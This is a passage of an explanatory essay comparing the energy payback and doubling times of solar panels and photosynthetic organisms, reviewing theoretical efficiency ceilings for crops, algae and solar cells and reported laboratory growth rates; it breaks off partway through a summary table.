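# Photosynthetic efficiency and the limits of solar-powered growth, in biology and in industry

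## The quantities that set a sunlight-powered doubling time

In photosynthesis, plants, algae and some bacteria use sunlight to build their own substance, or biomass, from carbon dioxide, water and dissolved salts. Photosynthetic efficiency is the share of the energy in all incoming sunlight that ends up as chemical energy in biomass. It is only one to a few percent, even for fast growers. Solar panels now on sale convert more than 20% of the energy in sunlight into electricity.

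Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than algae do, but algae can double much faster. An alga that stores about 3% of the sunlight falling on it can double its mass in a day. A panel that converts 20% takes about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make it. An industry that made panels using only power from its own panels would therefore take most of a year to double, about 250 times as long as the alga.

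Forecasters of AI-run industry are interested in this gap because they expect an automated industrial base, in which factories, mines, power systems and robots can together make more of themselves without human labour. The supply of workers would no longer limit its growth, which might depend instead on how fast its energy supply could copy itself. Some of these forecasters cite algae as evidence that sunlight can support very fast copying.

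### Sunlight, efficiency and the energy in biomass

A surface that faces the sun at noon under a clear sky receives about 1,000 watts per square metre (a watt is one joule per second). Night, cloud and slanting light bring the average far below that. *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* (Clamons, 2025) gives an average of 340 W/m² for the sunlight that arrives at the planet, taken over the whole sphere and over day and night, and estimates that the atmosphere absorbs or reflects roughly half. That leaves an average of about 170 W/m² at the surface. Level ground around San José in California, a sunny place, receives about 1,820 kilowatt-hours per square metre in a year, or an average of 208 W/m². A fair round figure for a good site is 200 W/m², which comes to 17 megajoules (MJ) per square metre over the 86,400 seconds of a day.

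Writers on photosynthesis calculate efficiency with different denominators. Clamons uses a best case of about 10% for plants, counting only the light that a plant absorbs. Casey Handmer, who reviewed the essay, objected in a footnote that efficiency is usually measured as the share of incoming light energy that the plant stores, and that by this measure the best plants reach about 1% at the peak of their growth. The denominator explains only part of that tenfold difference. About half the energy of sunlight lies outside the wavelengths that most photosynthesis can use, and leaves reflect or transmit some of the rest, so counting all incoming light lowers the 10% figure to perhaps 4 or 5%. The remaining difference is between a theoretical maximum and what plants achieve in the field.

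Researchers who grow algae often use another denominator, photosynthetically active radiation, the light between roughly 400 and 700 nanometres. *An enclosed rotating floating photobioreactor (RFP) powered by flowing water*, a study of a vessel for growing microalgae, defines efficiency this way. A figure on that scale has to be halved before it can be compared with a solar panel's efficiency, because 6% of the usable light is about 3% of all the light.

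The same study puts the energy content of algal biomass grown without stress at 20 MJ/kg. Other published values for algae run up to about 24 MJ/kg because some cells contain more oil, which holds about 38 MJ/kg, compared with 16 or 17 for protein and carbohydrate. Cells usually accumulate oil when they run short of nitrogen and stop dividing, so 20 is a reasonable value for a fast-growing culture. If the true value were 24, every biomass yield below would fall by a sixth.

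These numbers together give areal productivity, the dry biomass that a square metre produces in a day:

areal productivity = efficiency × sunlight / energy content of biomass

At a good site each percentage point of efficiency is worth 0.17 MJ, or 8.6 grams, per square metre per day.

### The energy that goes into a collector

A photosynthetic cell grows using its own output, but a solar panel has to be manufactured. Manufacturers mine quartz, reduce it to silicon, purify the silicon, grow crystals, slice them and assemble the slices behind glass. The total energy used to make a panel from raw materials is its embodied energy. Its energy payback time is how long it must run to deliver that much energy.

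The idea of feeding that output back into a panel factory dates from the 1970s. Lindmayer (1977), in *Solar breeder*, calculated for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that a typical panel then had an energy payback time of 6.4 years, or 3.8 years under more favourable conditions. The work was done at Solarex, a solar manufacturer in Maryland. Its final report, by Lindmayer, Wihl and colleagues (1977), *Energy Requirement for the Production of Silicon Solar Arrays*, describes the solar breeder as a plant that makes panels with power from its own roof and either sells them or adds them to the roof. The engineers' goal for panels on the ground was a payback time of about one year, which present-day panels at good sites have roughly reached.

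The Solarex accounts split embodied energy into the power used directly in production, the energy in the incoming materials, and the energy in the machines and buildings. All three count for a system that copies itself. A breeder that ran its furnaces on sunlight but bought glass and steel made with coal would only appear self-sufficient.

A panel's embodied energy and its output also have to be measured on the same basis. Life-cycle studies often convert electricity into the fuel a power station would have burned to produce it, which gives about two or three times as many joules. Counting the embodied energy that way but the panel's output as plain electricity makes the calculated payback time too long.

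### The doubling-time relation

Take a stock of collectors with total area A. They may be panels or a film of algae. Let S be the sunlight on each square metre per day, η the efficiency, and E the energy invested in each square metre of collector. In one day the stock delivers η × S × A. If all of that goes into new collectors, and each new square metre costs E, the area grows by η × S × A / E. The growth in a day is thus a fixed proportion of whatever area is already at work:

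growth rate = η × S / E

Any stock that grows at a constant proportional rate doubles in ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by that rate, so

doubling time = ln 2 × E / (η × S)

The fraction E / (η × S) is the energy payback time, so the doubling time is 0.69 payback times. It is shorter than one payback time because growth compounds, with new collectors contributing as soon as they are in place, well before the original ones have generated the energy it took to build them.

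If the solar breeder sells every panel and never enlarges its roof, its growth doesn't compound. Its output stays constant, so the world's stock of its panels grows linearly. The stock doubles after one payback time, the next doubling takes two more, and the one after that takes four. Lindmayer and colleagues calculated that such a plant returns all the energy it borrowed, including the energy in its first roof, after √2 (about 1.4) payback times if it makes all its materials and equipment in-house, and later if it buys them. For a plant that adds panels to its own roof, they found the equations too complex to solve by hand and used a computer model. The simple relation above leaves out most of the factors that made their equations hard to solve.

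### An alga and a panel

The two cases that follow are arithmetic on round numbers, meant to show sizes. They are not measurements.

An alga at 3% efficiency stores 0.52 MJ per square metre per day, which is 26 grams of new dry biomass. For a doubling time of one day, the relation gives E = 0.75 MJ/m². At 20 MJ/kg, that is 37 grams of standing biomass (the dry mass of living material present at a given moment) on each square metre, less than half the mass of a sheet of office paper of the same area, which weighs about 80 grams. With ten times as much standing biomass per square metre, the alga would take ten days to double at the same efficiency.

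If the panel is 20% efficient, as Clamons also assumes for modern solar farms, and loses a fifth of its output to heat, dust, wiring and power conversion, its net efficiency is 16% and it delivers 2.8 MJ per square metre per day. A payback time of one year then implies an embodied energy of about 1,000 MJ/m² and a doubling time of about 250 days.

| | Alga | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight (MJ/m² per day) | 17.3 | 17.3 |
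| Net efficiency | 3% | 16% |
| Output (MJ/m² per day) | 0.52 | 2.8 |
| Energy invested (MJ/m²) | 0.75 | 1,010 |
| Payback time | 1.4 days | 365 days |
| Doubling time | 1 day | 253 days |

The panel is about five times as efficient, but each square metre has about 1,350 times as much energy invested in it. More efficient solar cells cannot close that gap. Even if a panel could convert all the sunlight it received, which is impossible, it would take 40 days to double with the same embodied energy. To double in a day at its present efficiency, the panel would have to embody only 4 MJ/m², the energy in about 200 grams of dry algae.

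Most of the difference is in mass. A glass-fronted panel weighs roughly 10 kilograms per square metre, about 270 times the alga's 37 grams. Their energy per kilogram is much closer, at about 100 MJ for the panel and 20 MJ for the alga.

Even part of that factor of five comes from how the energy is counted. The 20 MJ/kg for biomass is the chemical energy left in the finished cell. The energy the alga used for respiration and protein assembly has already been subtracted from its efficiency. A panel's embodied energy, by contrast, includes the waste heat from every furnace in its supply chain. Counting the alga's respiration and protein assembly in its E instead would raise its efficiency and E in proportion, leaving the doubling time unchanged. Doubling time is therefore a safer basis for comparison than efficiency or invested energy alone.

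The alga's result also depends on how thin the film can be. At Handmer's 1% efficiency, it would gain 8.6 grams per square metre a day and could double daily only if the film held about 12 grams per square metre. A film that thin may let a good deal of light through to the bottom of the tank, which would lower its efficiency. η and E are therefore not independent in a living collector, because beyond some point thinning the culture to reduce E also reduces η.

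### What the relation assumes

Real industries come nowhere near reinvesting all of their output. If a fraction f of the output goes into new collectors, the doubling time lengthens to 0.69/f payback times. An industry's actual growth rate multiplied by its payback time gives the share of its own output that its expansion consumes. If that share is above one, the industry is growing on energy from elsewhere.

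For years, the solar industry used more energy to grow than its panels produced. *Global solar photovoltaic industry is likely now a net energy producer* (Golden, 2013) reported a Stanford finding that the electricity from all installed panels had probably only just overtaken the energy used for the industry's continued growth, most of which had come from fossil fuels. A solar industry's own output therefore limits how fast it can grow only if it has no outside energy supply.

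Solar power is growing much more slowly than its energy payback time allows. Clamons estimates that the world's panels take in about 1,200 gigawatts of sunlight, says that 18,000 would match present electricity demand, and expects current growth to reach that level around 2040. Fifteenfold growth in fifteen years is a doubling about every four years. With a one-year payback, growth at that rate uses about 18% of the panels' output. Reinvesting all of the output would achieve the same increase in under three years, so something other than energy payback must be limiting growth. Demand, money and labour are the obvious candidates.

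The relation also assumes no delay between spending energy and getting a working collector. In *Deriving an Improved Dynamic EROI to Provide Better Information for Energy Planners*, Kessides and Wade (2011) criticised the standard measures, payback time and the ratio of energy returned to energy invested, because they ignore when in a power system's life energy is spent or produced, and so don't show how fast the system could grow. They proposed an "infrastructure doubling time" that accounts for when the initial energy must be invested.

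The effect is easy to estimate. If the energy goes in a time τ before the collector starts up, it must come from a fleet that was smaller by the factor e^(−rτ), where r is the growth rate, and the condition for growth becomes

r × payback time × e^(rτ) = 1

A lag of three months lengthens the panel's doubling time from about 250 days to 310. For a much lighter collector with a payback time of ten days, the same lag would lengthen the doubling time from 7 days to 37, so the lag would account for most of it.

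The relation also assumes that E is constant and that collectors never wear out, neither of which is quite true. Building a factory takes energy, which adds little to the energy needed per panel if the factory runs for decades. It adds more in an industry that doubles every few months, because most factories are new and have made few panels. Wear barely affects the doubling time if panels last 25 years and have a payback time of one year. If they last only two payback times, the doubling time rises from 0.69 to 0.87 payback times, and if they last less than one, the stock cannot sustain itself.

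Finally, continued doubling requires fresh, unshaded ground and everything else a new collector needs. The alga doubles daily only if somebody keeps spreading it out. If it stays on its original square metre, it already catches the available light, so it gains the same 26 grams each day however much of it there is. After ten days it has grown about eightfold instead of a thousandfold.

Outside the laboratory, something other than light often limits growth. Clamons estimates that vegetation, plankton and solar panels together use only about 0.5% of the sunlight absorbed at the Earth's surface, and attributes the rest largely to shortages of water, nitrogen, phosphorus and, at sea, iron. The relation gives the shortest doubling time that energy permits, and any of these shortages can make the actual time longer.

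Space also limits growth, and faster doubling reaches that limit sooner. Starting from one square kilometre, an alga that doubled every day would cover all the land on Earth in 27 days, while solar panels that doubled every 250 days would take about 19 years.

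## The theoretical ceilings on photosynthesis and on solar cells

If a collector's embodied energy stays the same, making it twice as efficient halves its doubling time. In theory, a plant could store at most 4.6% or 6.0% of the sunlight that reaches it, depending on its type, and an alga perhaps 7%. An ordinary solar cell could turn at most about 32% into electricity.

### Where the sunlight goes in a leaf

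Zhu, Long and Ort (2010), in *Improving Photosynthetic Efficiency for Greater Yield*, followed 100 units of solar energy into a leaf and subtracted the smallest loss they thought possible at each step. They did this for the two main types of crop, C3 and C4. Most crops, including wheat, rice and soybean, are C3 plants. C4 plants, such as maize and sugarcane, have an extra set of reactions that concentrates carbon dioxide inside the leaf. They assumed a leaf at 30 °C in air with 387 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide, the level in 2009.

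| Stage | Energy left, C3 | Energy left, C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight on the leaf | 100 | 100 |
| After losing light outside 400–700 nm | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| After reflection and transmission | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| After surplus photon energy turns to heat | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| After making carbohydrate | 12.6 | 8.5 |
| After photorespiration | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| After respiration | 4.6 | 6.0 |

Leaves lose more than half of the energy in sunlight at the first step, because they let most infrared light pass through. Chlorophyll also absorbs green light weakly, so even a healthy leaf fails to absorb about a tenth of the light it could use.

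The third loss occurs when chlorophyll absorbs photons, or packets of light, that carry more energy than photosynthesis can use. A blue photon at 400 nm carries 75% more energy than a red one at 700 nm. Chlorophyll loses the difference as heat almost immediately, so the reactions that follow get the energy of a red photon whatever colour the leaf absorbed.

A C3 plant then loses two thirds of the remaining energy in making carbohydrate, and a C4 plant loses more than three quarters. This is the largest loss inside the leaf, and it results from the number of photons needed to capture each molecule of carbon dioxide.

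### Eight photons for each molecule of carbon dioxide

A leaf uses light to make NADPH, which carries electrons, and ATP, which supplies energy. Turning one molecule of carbon dioxide into carbohydrate takes two NADPH and three ATP. Each NADPH carries two electrons, so the leaf has to take four electrons from water.

Two protein complexes, photosystem II and photosystem I, move the electrons in series, and each uses one photon per electron. Moving four electrons therefore takes eight photons. It also drives 12 protons across a membrane. The leaf makes one ATP for every four protons that flow back, so the 12 protons yield the three ATP it needs.

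Carbohydrate containing one mole of carbon stores 477 kilojoules. Eight moles of red photons carry about 1,400 kilojoules. The leaf can therefore keep at most about 34% of the energy at this step, or 12.6 of the 37.2 units.

Three red photons carry enough energy to fix one molecule of CO2. But only 63% of a red photon's energy is thermodynamically available for work, according to Zhu and colleagues, which raises the minimum to five. Photosynthesis needs eight because it has two photosystems, and each uses one photon for every electron.

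C4 plants need two more ATP than C3 plants for each molecule of carbon dioxide, because they pump it to where they use it. Making the extra ATP takes another four photons, for a total of 12, and leaves 8.5 units of energy instead of 12.6.

In dim light, photosynthesis comes close to the eight-photon minimum. Melis (2009), in *Solar energy conversion efficiencies in photosynthesis*, cites measurements of 9.7 photons for the green alga *Chlorella* and 9.3 for a range of land plants. Breeders and engineers therefore have little to gain from improving this part of the process unless they replace the two-photosystem design.

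### Photorespiration and respiration

Rubisco, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide, also reacts with oxygen. The leaf cannot use one of the products directly and has to recycle it through photorespiration, which uses energy and releases some of the captured carbon dioxide. In a C3 plant, each reaction with oxygen uses up the energy of about nine photons, and at 30 °C photorespiration consumes nearly half the energy left at that stage.

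Photorespiration increases with temperature. Zhu and colleagues calculate that at 25 °C it raises the number of photons a C3 plant needs to fix one molecule of CO2 from eight to 13. That would put the C3 ceiling at about 5.4% at 25 °C, compared with 4.6% at 30 °C.

C4 plants largely avoid photorespiration because their Rubisco works in carbon dioxide so concentrated that it seldom reacts with oxygen. Whether this benefit outweighs the four extra photons it requires depends on how much carbon dioxide is in the air. An earlier version of the analysis, *What is the maximum efficiency with which photosynthesis can convert solar energy* (2008), estimated that the C4 advantage would disappear as atmospheric carbon dioxide approached 700 ppm. The present level is a little over 420 ppm.

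The last loss is respiration. Plants burn some of their sugar to build new tissue and keep existing tissue alive. In major crops, this uses a measured 30% to 60% of the carbon captured. Zhu and colleagues used 30% because they wanted the smallest loss compatible with healthy growth.

The share of energy lost to respiration is the least certain number in the budget. The photon requirement follows from known chemistry, but nobody has a theory of how little a plant could respire. If respiration used 60% of the energy captured by photosynthesis, the same calculation would give ceilings of 2.6% for C3 plants and 3.4% for C4 plants.

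### Why the ceilings for algae are higher

Melis put the maximum conversion of sunlight into biomass at 8–10%, well above either figure for land plants. He started from the measured requirement of 9.5 photons per molecule of carbon dioxide and from an average day in the United States, which supplies about 35 moles of usable photons per square metre, enough to make 110 grams of carbohydrate. Subtracting 10% for respiration and 20% for photorespiration and other metabolism left 77 grams.

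On Melis's assumptions, about 7% is a fairer ceiling for finished biomass than 8–10%. Carbohydrate holds about 16 MJ/kg, so the 77 grams store 1.2 MJ, or 6.8% of the 18 MJ of sunlight that Melis assumed for the day. Only the full 110 grams, before any respiration or photorespiration, reach 9.7%. Algal biomass holds more energy per kilogram than carbohydrate, but an alga that turns sugar into richer material ends up with fewer grams.

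Even 7% is higher than the land-plant figures, and two of Melis's assumptions account for the difference from C3 plants. Many algae can concentrate carbon dioxide around Rubisco, so they lose less energy to photorespiration. Melis subtracted 20% for photorespiration and other metabolism together, whereas the C3 plant in Zhu and colleagues' budget loses nearly half its remaining energy to photorespiration alone. A loss that large would lower Melis's result from 6.8% to about 4%. He also subtracted only 10% for respiration, and using Zhu and colleagues' 30% would by itself lower his result to 4.9%.

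His 10% is probably too low for a culture outdoors. It comes from comparing an alga's oxygen use in the dark with its oxygen production in saturating light. Cells outdoors spend about half their time in darkness, when they respire but don't photosynthesize.

The plant physiologist Walker (2009) rejected the higher figure. He put the ceiling at about 4.5% for both C3 plants and microalgae, and argued that accepting 10% had led promoters of algal fuel to exaggerate their yields. Melis does not dispute the figures for land plants. *Optimizing Antenna Size to Maximize Photosynthetic Efficiency* (Ort, Zhu and Melis, 2010) gives 4.6% and 6.0% as the theoretical maximums for C3 and C4 crops.

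Doubling times differ modestly between 4.5% and 7% efficiency. With 17.3 MJ of sunlight per square metre per day, an alga would produce about 60 grams of biomass per square metre per day at 7% and about 39 at 4.5%. A film of 37 grams, which doubles in a day at 3% efficiency, would double in 10 hours at 7% and in 16 hours at 4.5%. These times don't account for cells using bright sunlight less efficiently than dim light.

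### Light saturation

As light gets brighter, photosynthesis first speeds up in proportion and then levels off. Slattery and Ort (2021), in *Photosynthetic Efficiency Improvement*, say that a C3 leaf reaches its top rate at about 25% of the sunlight available on a cloudless summer day, so absorbing more light than that doesn't increase photosynthesis.

According to Zhu and colleagues, a leaf can use more than 80% of the photons it absorbs in low light, but it may use only 25% at half of full sunlight and less than 10% in full sunlight. A healthy leaf adapted to bright conditions stays near its maximum efficiency only up to about a tenth of full sunlight.

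In bright light, photosynthesis is limited mostly by chemistry. Rubisco works slowly, and plants compensate by making so much of it that it is the most abundant protein in the biosphere. In well-fertilised C3 grain crops, the leaf cells may have no room for more. The chain that carries electrons between the two photosystems also has a maximum rate.

Absorbed energy that a leaf cannot use would damage its photosynthetic machinery, so the leaf turns much of it into heat. This response takes time to switch off. When a cloud or another leaf shades it, the leaf keeps wasting light for a while, although it could now use all of it.

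Algae have the same problem. In the cultures Melis describes, photosynthesis saturates at about 400 micromoles of photons per square metre per second, while full sunlight can reach 2,500. On a clear day in late spring, cells at the surface would be saturated from about 7 a.m. to 5 p.m. When the sun is strongest, they would waste more than 80% of the light they absorb. Cells deeper in the culture receive less light and use a larger share of it, so Melis estimates the loss over the whole depth and the whole day at about 60%.

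Saturation also means that an alga cannot be most efficient and grow fastest at the same time. A cell grows fastest when it has all the light its enzymes can process, and at that point it is already wasting some. It is most efficient in dim light, when it grows slowly. Spreading a culture into a thinner film gives each cell more light, so it grows faster, up to the limit set by its enzymes. Beyond that limit, thinner films and brighter sunlight no longer shorten the doubling time, because the efficiency η in the doubling-time relation falls in inverse proportion to the light per cell.

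### From a leaf to a field

Zhu and colleagues left light saturation out of their budget because they wanted the theoretical maximum. Yin and Struik (2015), in *Constraints to the potential efficiency of converting solar radiation into phytoenergy*, included it and several other losses to estimate the efficiency well-managed annual crops can reach over a season. They assumed 25 °C, 400 ppm of carbon dioxide and 20 MJ of sunlight per square metre over a 15-hour day.

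| Stage | C3 (%) | C4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight photons per molecule, no later losses | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| With imperfect photosystems | 10.3 | 10.6 |
| With electrons diverted to other uses | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| With photorespiration | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| With light saturation, for one leaf at the top | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| For the whole canopy | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| With incomplete ground cover and respiration | 2.2 | 3.0 |

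All these percentages are shares of the energy in the whole solar spectrum. Zhu and colleagues also calculate a figure of 12.3%, but theirs is the C4 ceiling as a share of photosynthetically active radiation, equivalent to 6.0% of all sunlight.

The two analyses first differ at the photosystems. Zhu and colleagues assumed that every photon reaching a photosystem moves an electron. Yin and Struik used efficiencies of 78% for photosystem II and 92% for photosystem I in dim light. They also accounted for electrons that plants use for other processes, such as processing nitrate. This diversion is much larger in C4 plants because it includes the electrons used to power the pumping of carbon dioxide.

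With photorespiration included, C3 and C4 leaves are almost equally efficient in dim light. At 25 °C, a C4 leaf uses nearly as much energy to concentrate CO2 as it saves by reducing photorespiration. C4 leaves are more efficient in bright light because C3 leaves saturate at lower light levels.

The efficiency then rises again, from 2.8% to 4.2% in C3 plants, when Yin and Struik calculate it for a canopy instead of a single leaf. Leaves at the top receive more light than they can use, but many leaves below are shaded and use light efficiently. A canopy could reach 4.7% if the plant distributed its nitrogen, which it needs for enzymes, to match the light at each level, but real plants distribute it too evenly. Longer days also raise efficiency, because the same amount of light arrives at a lower intensity.

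Much of the final loss comes from bare ground, because an annual crop begins as scattered seedlings and its leaves die off at the end of the season. Yin and Struik estimate that this reduces a C3 crop's potential by 25% and a C4 crop's by 20%. Respiration takes 30% of what remains, the same share that Zhu and colleagues assumed.

A culture that covers its surface all year has no such gaps. Without the ground-cover loss, the final figures would be about 2.9% for C3 plants and 3.6% for C4 plants. These are more realistic for a permanently dense green surface in full sun than 4.6% and 6.0%, and they support the rounded 3% used for the alga in the doubling-time example.

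### What solar cells lose

A solar cell has no enzymes to saturate, so its current rises almost in proportion to the light and it stays efficient at noon. But it shares two losses with a leaf.

An ordinary solar cell contains one light-absorbing semiconductor with a threshold energy called the bandgap. Photons below the threshold pass through. Each photon above it frees one electron, and any energy beyond the threshold turns to heat. A leaf loses infrared light and the surplus energy of blue photons for the same reasons. Silicon's threshold is lower than a leaf's, so it can absorb light at wavelengths up to nearly 1,200 nm, while photosynthesis mostly stops at 700 nm.

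Lowering the minimum photon energy that a solar cell can absorb lets it use more photons but reduces the energy it gets from each. The best compromise gives a cell with one semiconductor junction a maximum efficiency of about 32% in unconcentrated sunlight, known as the Shockley–Queisser limit (Blankenship, Tiede and Barber, 2011, *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement*).

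Biomass stores energy and electricity does not, so for a fairer comparison Blankenship and colleagues considered devices that use sunlight to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, which stores almost the same energy per electron as making carbohydrate. They put the limit at about 24% for a one-material device working at a practical speed and about 12% for photosynthesis making glucose. The known losses then reduce the photosynthesis figure to 4.6% or 6.0%.

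Much of that gap arises because the two photosystems absorb nearly the same colours and so compete for the same photons. Blankenship and colleagues estimate that this nearly halves the efficiency compared with two photosystems tuned to different parts of the spectrum.

Tandem solar cells avoid the problem by stacking two semiconductors with different thresholds. The upper one absorbs the more energetic photons and lets the rest through to the lower one. Blankenship and colleagues give a limit of nearly 40% for tandem devices that split water. The usual theoretical limit for tandem cells that only generate electricity is about 45%. More exotic designs, such as cells that collect electrons before they lose their surplus energy, could in principle reach 66%.

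The remaining losses in the leaf's energy budget have no counterpart in the solar-cell limit, because a solar cell does not fix carbon, photorespire or build itself.

If a panel's efficiency rose from 20% to the one-junction limit, with the same embodied energy and the same losses in wiring and power conversion, its doubling time would fall from about 250 days to about 160. At 45% efficiency, it would be about 110 days.

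### Attempts to approach the ceilings, or raise them

Most of the waste in bright light starts with the antenna, the array of chlorophyll molecules that gathers light for the photosystems. An alga may have up to 600 chlorophyll molecules around a pair of photosystems, although the pair can assemble with as few as 132. A large antenna is useful in the wild even when it collects more light than the alga can use, because it shades competitors, but in a tank it blocks light from the rest of the culture.

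Melis proposed growing mutants with smaller antennae. Cells at the surface would absorb less, and more light would reach those below. Early experiments showed that such cells saturate at higher light levels and suffer less damage, and that their cultures produce more. Melis estimates that productivity could rise as much as threefold.

A threefold gain looks too optimistic for a culture that is already doing well. If 60% of the light is wasted over the day, eliminating all of that waste would multiply output by 2.5. The best small cultures that Melis cites convert about 3% of sunlight, and tripling that would give 9%, more than the 7% that his own assumptions allow. A threefold gain is easier to believe for a dense, badly lit culture that starts well below 3%.

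Crops would also benefit from switching off their protection against excess light more quickly, because leaves in a field pass in and out of shadow all day and every delay wastes usable light. Stomata, the pores that admit carbon dioxide, are also slow to open when the light returns. Slattery and Ort describe an experiment in which adding a synthetic potassium channel to the cells around the stomata made them respond faster. The experiment used *Arabidopsis*, a small weed that biologists use as a model, so the result is weak evidence about crop yields.

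Yin and Struik estimated the combined effect of such changes. They assumed that breeders or engineers could reduce the light energy that leaves lose as heat, make leaves more upright so that light reaches further down, distribute nitrogen better and keep the ground covered for longer. Moderate improvements in all of these raised the C3 figure from 2.2% to 3.6% and the C4 figure from 3.0% to 4.1%. They call these values a personal opinion. Reducing the heat loss was among the most important changes, and without that reduction the C3 result would be about a tenth lower.

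Their estimate assumes that photorespiration stays as it is. Suppressing it completely, without other losses, would raise the C3 ceiling from 4.6% to about 8.8% at 30 °C, but nobody knows how to do that. A photorespiratory bypass is a set of added enzymes that recycles the unwanted product by a less wasteful route. It reduces the loss from each reaction with oxygen, and so recovers only part of the total. By 2010, according to Zhu and colleagues, a bypass had made model plants more productive.

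Biologists have had less success with Rubisco itself. Versions of the enzyme that distinguish better between carbon dioxide and oxygen tend to work more slowly. In 2021 Slattery and Ort reported that efforts to redesign Rubisco had failed even with a detailed map of its atoms, and that transplanting it between species had had only limited success. A long-running project to give rice the C4 system had made considerable progress in identifying the genes, but it also requires changes to leaf anatomy.

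Raising photosynthesis matters much less if plants can't turn the extra into growth. A 2002 field trial in Urbana, Illinois, suggests that they can, though some crop scientists had doubted it. Researchers grew soybeans in four plots of ordinary air and four plots enriched to 550 ppm of carbon dioxide, which suppresses photorespiration without any genetic change. Zhu and colleagues report that photosynthesis in the leaves rose by about 23% over the season, total biomass by 18% and seed yield by 15%. Most of the gain in photosynthesis therefore carried through to biomass and seed, with some lost at each stage. The trial covered one variety in one season, and a genetic change might not have the same effect as extra carbon dioxide.

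Zhu and colleagues believed that all the available improvements together could more than double the yield potential of major crops. Yin and Struik's figures imply gains of about 60% for C3 crops and 40% for C4 crops. Zhu and colleagues' estimate is higher partly because it includes better Rubisco and photorespiratory bypasses. Yin and Struik also warn against multiplying the separate gains, because once one limit on a leaf is removed, another soon takes effect.

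These changes all bring plants closer to the existing ceilings or reduce photorespiration. Blankenship and colleagues also discuss changing which light photosynthesis can use. The simplest version would extend absorption into the far-red, just beyond 700 nm. Sunlight between 700 and 750 nm contains nearly a fifth as many photons as the whole band plants can already use, so using them equally well could raise a plant's ceiling from 4.6% to about 5.5%, or from 6.0% to about 7.1%.

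Retuning one of the two photosystems to a different part of the spectrum could raise the limit much more, perhaps nearly doubling it, but would require rebuilding the core of the photosynthetic machinery. Either change would mainly benefit shaded leaves and the darker parts of the day, because a leaf that is already saturated at noon can't use more photons until its enzymes work faster.

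## How fast algae and plants double in the laboratory

The limits on photosynthesis restrict how much biomass a square metre can add in a day, but not how quickly one well-lit cell can copy itself. In the laboratory, the fastest photosynthetic cells double in about two hours. The fastest floating plants take about 30 hours, and rice takes roughly 11 days.

### The fastest cells

The organisms with the shortest doubling times are single-celled green algae and cyanobacteria, which are bacteria that photosynthesize much as plants do. *Synechococcus elongatus UTEX 2973, a fast growing cyanobacterial chassis for biosynthesis* (Yu, Liberton and colleagues, 2015) reports a doubling time of 1.9 hours for that strain at 41 °C with 3% carbon dioxide, under steady white light of 500 micromoles of photons per square metre per second (µmol for short; full sunlight can reach 2,500). At 38 °C it took 2.3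 hours.

Two biologists described a fast strain of this kind in 1955, but the copy in a Texas culture collection later lost its speed. Yu and colleagues recovered a fast strain from a single colony that could still grow at 38 °C. A close relative, PCC 7942, took 4.1 hours to double under similar conditions, although the two genomes are 99.8% identical. *Adjustments to Photosystem Stoichiometry and Electron Transfer Proteins* (Ungerer, Lin and colleagues, 2018) reports a threefold difference in speed. *Genomic imprints of unparalleled growth* (Murik, Geffen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the slower strain grew significantly faster after biologists replaced three of its genes with the faster strain's versions. The slower strain had therefore not been growing as fast as photosynthesis allows.

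*The primary transcriptome of the fast-growing cyanobacterium Synechococcus elongatus UTEX 2973* reports that the light and heat that best suit this strain are lethal to several standard laboratory strains. One of those, *Synechocystis*, doubles in 5 to 6 hours with extra carbon dioxide, according to *Toward Sustainability*, a review of light-driven chemical production by microbes. The review also gives a growth rate of 1.32 per day at 150 µmol, or a doubling in about 13 hours. In *Effect of salinity on scytonemin yield in endolithic cyanobacteria*, eight strains from inside rocks in the Atacama Desert grew at only 0.17 to 0.24 per day, doubling every three to four days even in a nutrient solution.

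The fastest-growing green alga on record is *Chlorella ohadii*, which doubles in about two hours. Biologists found it in desert sand crusts in Israel, which are wet enough for growth only briefly, around dawn, so starting to grow quickly is a large advantage. Murik and colleagues cite doubling times of two hours or less at 35 °C and 3,000 µmol, which is brighter than full sunlight. *Constraint‐based metabolic modeling reveals metabolic properties underpinning the unprecedented growth* gives about 1.4 hours, and a review by Geffen, Matityahu and colleagues (2026), *Extending the limits of algal growth and stress resilience*, gives 1.5 to 2.5 hours.

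Nobody has established what limits the maximum growth rate. One proposal is that a cell can grow only as fast as its ribosomes, the machines that assemble protein, can make more protein. Another is that the cell runs out of room for the proteins it needs. The *C. ohadii* genome has unusually many copies of the ribosome genes, and protein synthesis rates in *C. ohadii* and two slower-growing algae closely track their growth rates. Both results fit the first proposal fairly well, but neither rules out the second.

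A third fast organism, *Picochlorum celeri*, is a green alga from the Texas coast that grows in seawater. It doubles in about two hours but needs at least 1,000 µmol of light to do so, according to *Cas9 deletion of lutein biosynthesis in the marine alga Picochlorum celeri*. *Efficient Green Light Acclimation of the Green Algae Picochlorum sp* reports that an unnamed species of the same genus grew at 0.55 per day, or one doubling in 30 hours, in shaken flasks at 200 µmol. The experimenters concluded that light was limiting its growth, but the two algae may also be different species, so light may not explain the whole fifteenfold difference.

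### Duckweeds, and the crop that doubles in a day

Duckweeds, small plants that float on still water, come closest to the one-day doubling time often claimed for fast-growing crops. *Relative in vitro growth rates of duckweeds (Lemnaceae)* (Ziegler, Adelmann and colleagues, 2015) compared 39 clones from 13 species, all grown under the same laboratory conditions. The fastest doubled in 1.34 days and the slowest in 4.54. Over a week, the fastest would multiply 38-fold and the slowest threefold. Growth rates varied more with the clones' place of origin than with their species.

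*Wolffia*, a rootless duckweed, may be slightly faster. *Structural and functional properties of bacterial communities associated with rootless duckweed* gives it a doubling time of one to two days, but the paper's growth rates of 0.155 to 0.559 per day correspond to 1.2 to 4.5 days. In *Lemna gibba Clones Show Differences in Phenotypic Responses to the Light Environment*, the fastest clone of another duckweed doubled in just under 1.3 days. The shortest doubling time achieved in practice seems to be about 30 hours.

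*Duckweed (Wolffia globosa, Wolffia arrhiza, and Lemna minor) as novel therapeutic food* gives rice a growth rate of 6.42% per day, so it doubles in about 11 days.

The table below collects these figures. An asterisk marks a doubling time calculated from a published growth rate, by dividing 0.69 by the rate.

| Organism | Light (µmol) | Other conditions | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chlorella ohadii* | 3,000 | 35 °C | 2 hours or less |
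| *Synechococcus* UTEX 2973 | 500 | 41 °C, 3% CO₂ | 1.9 hours |
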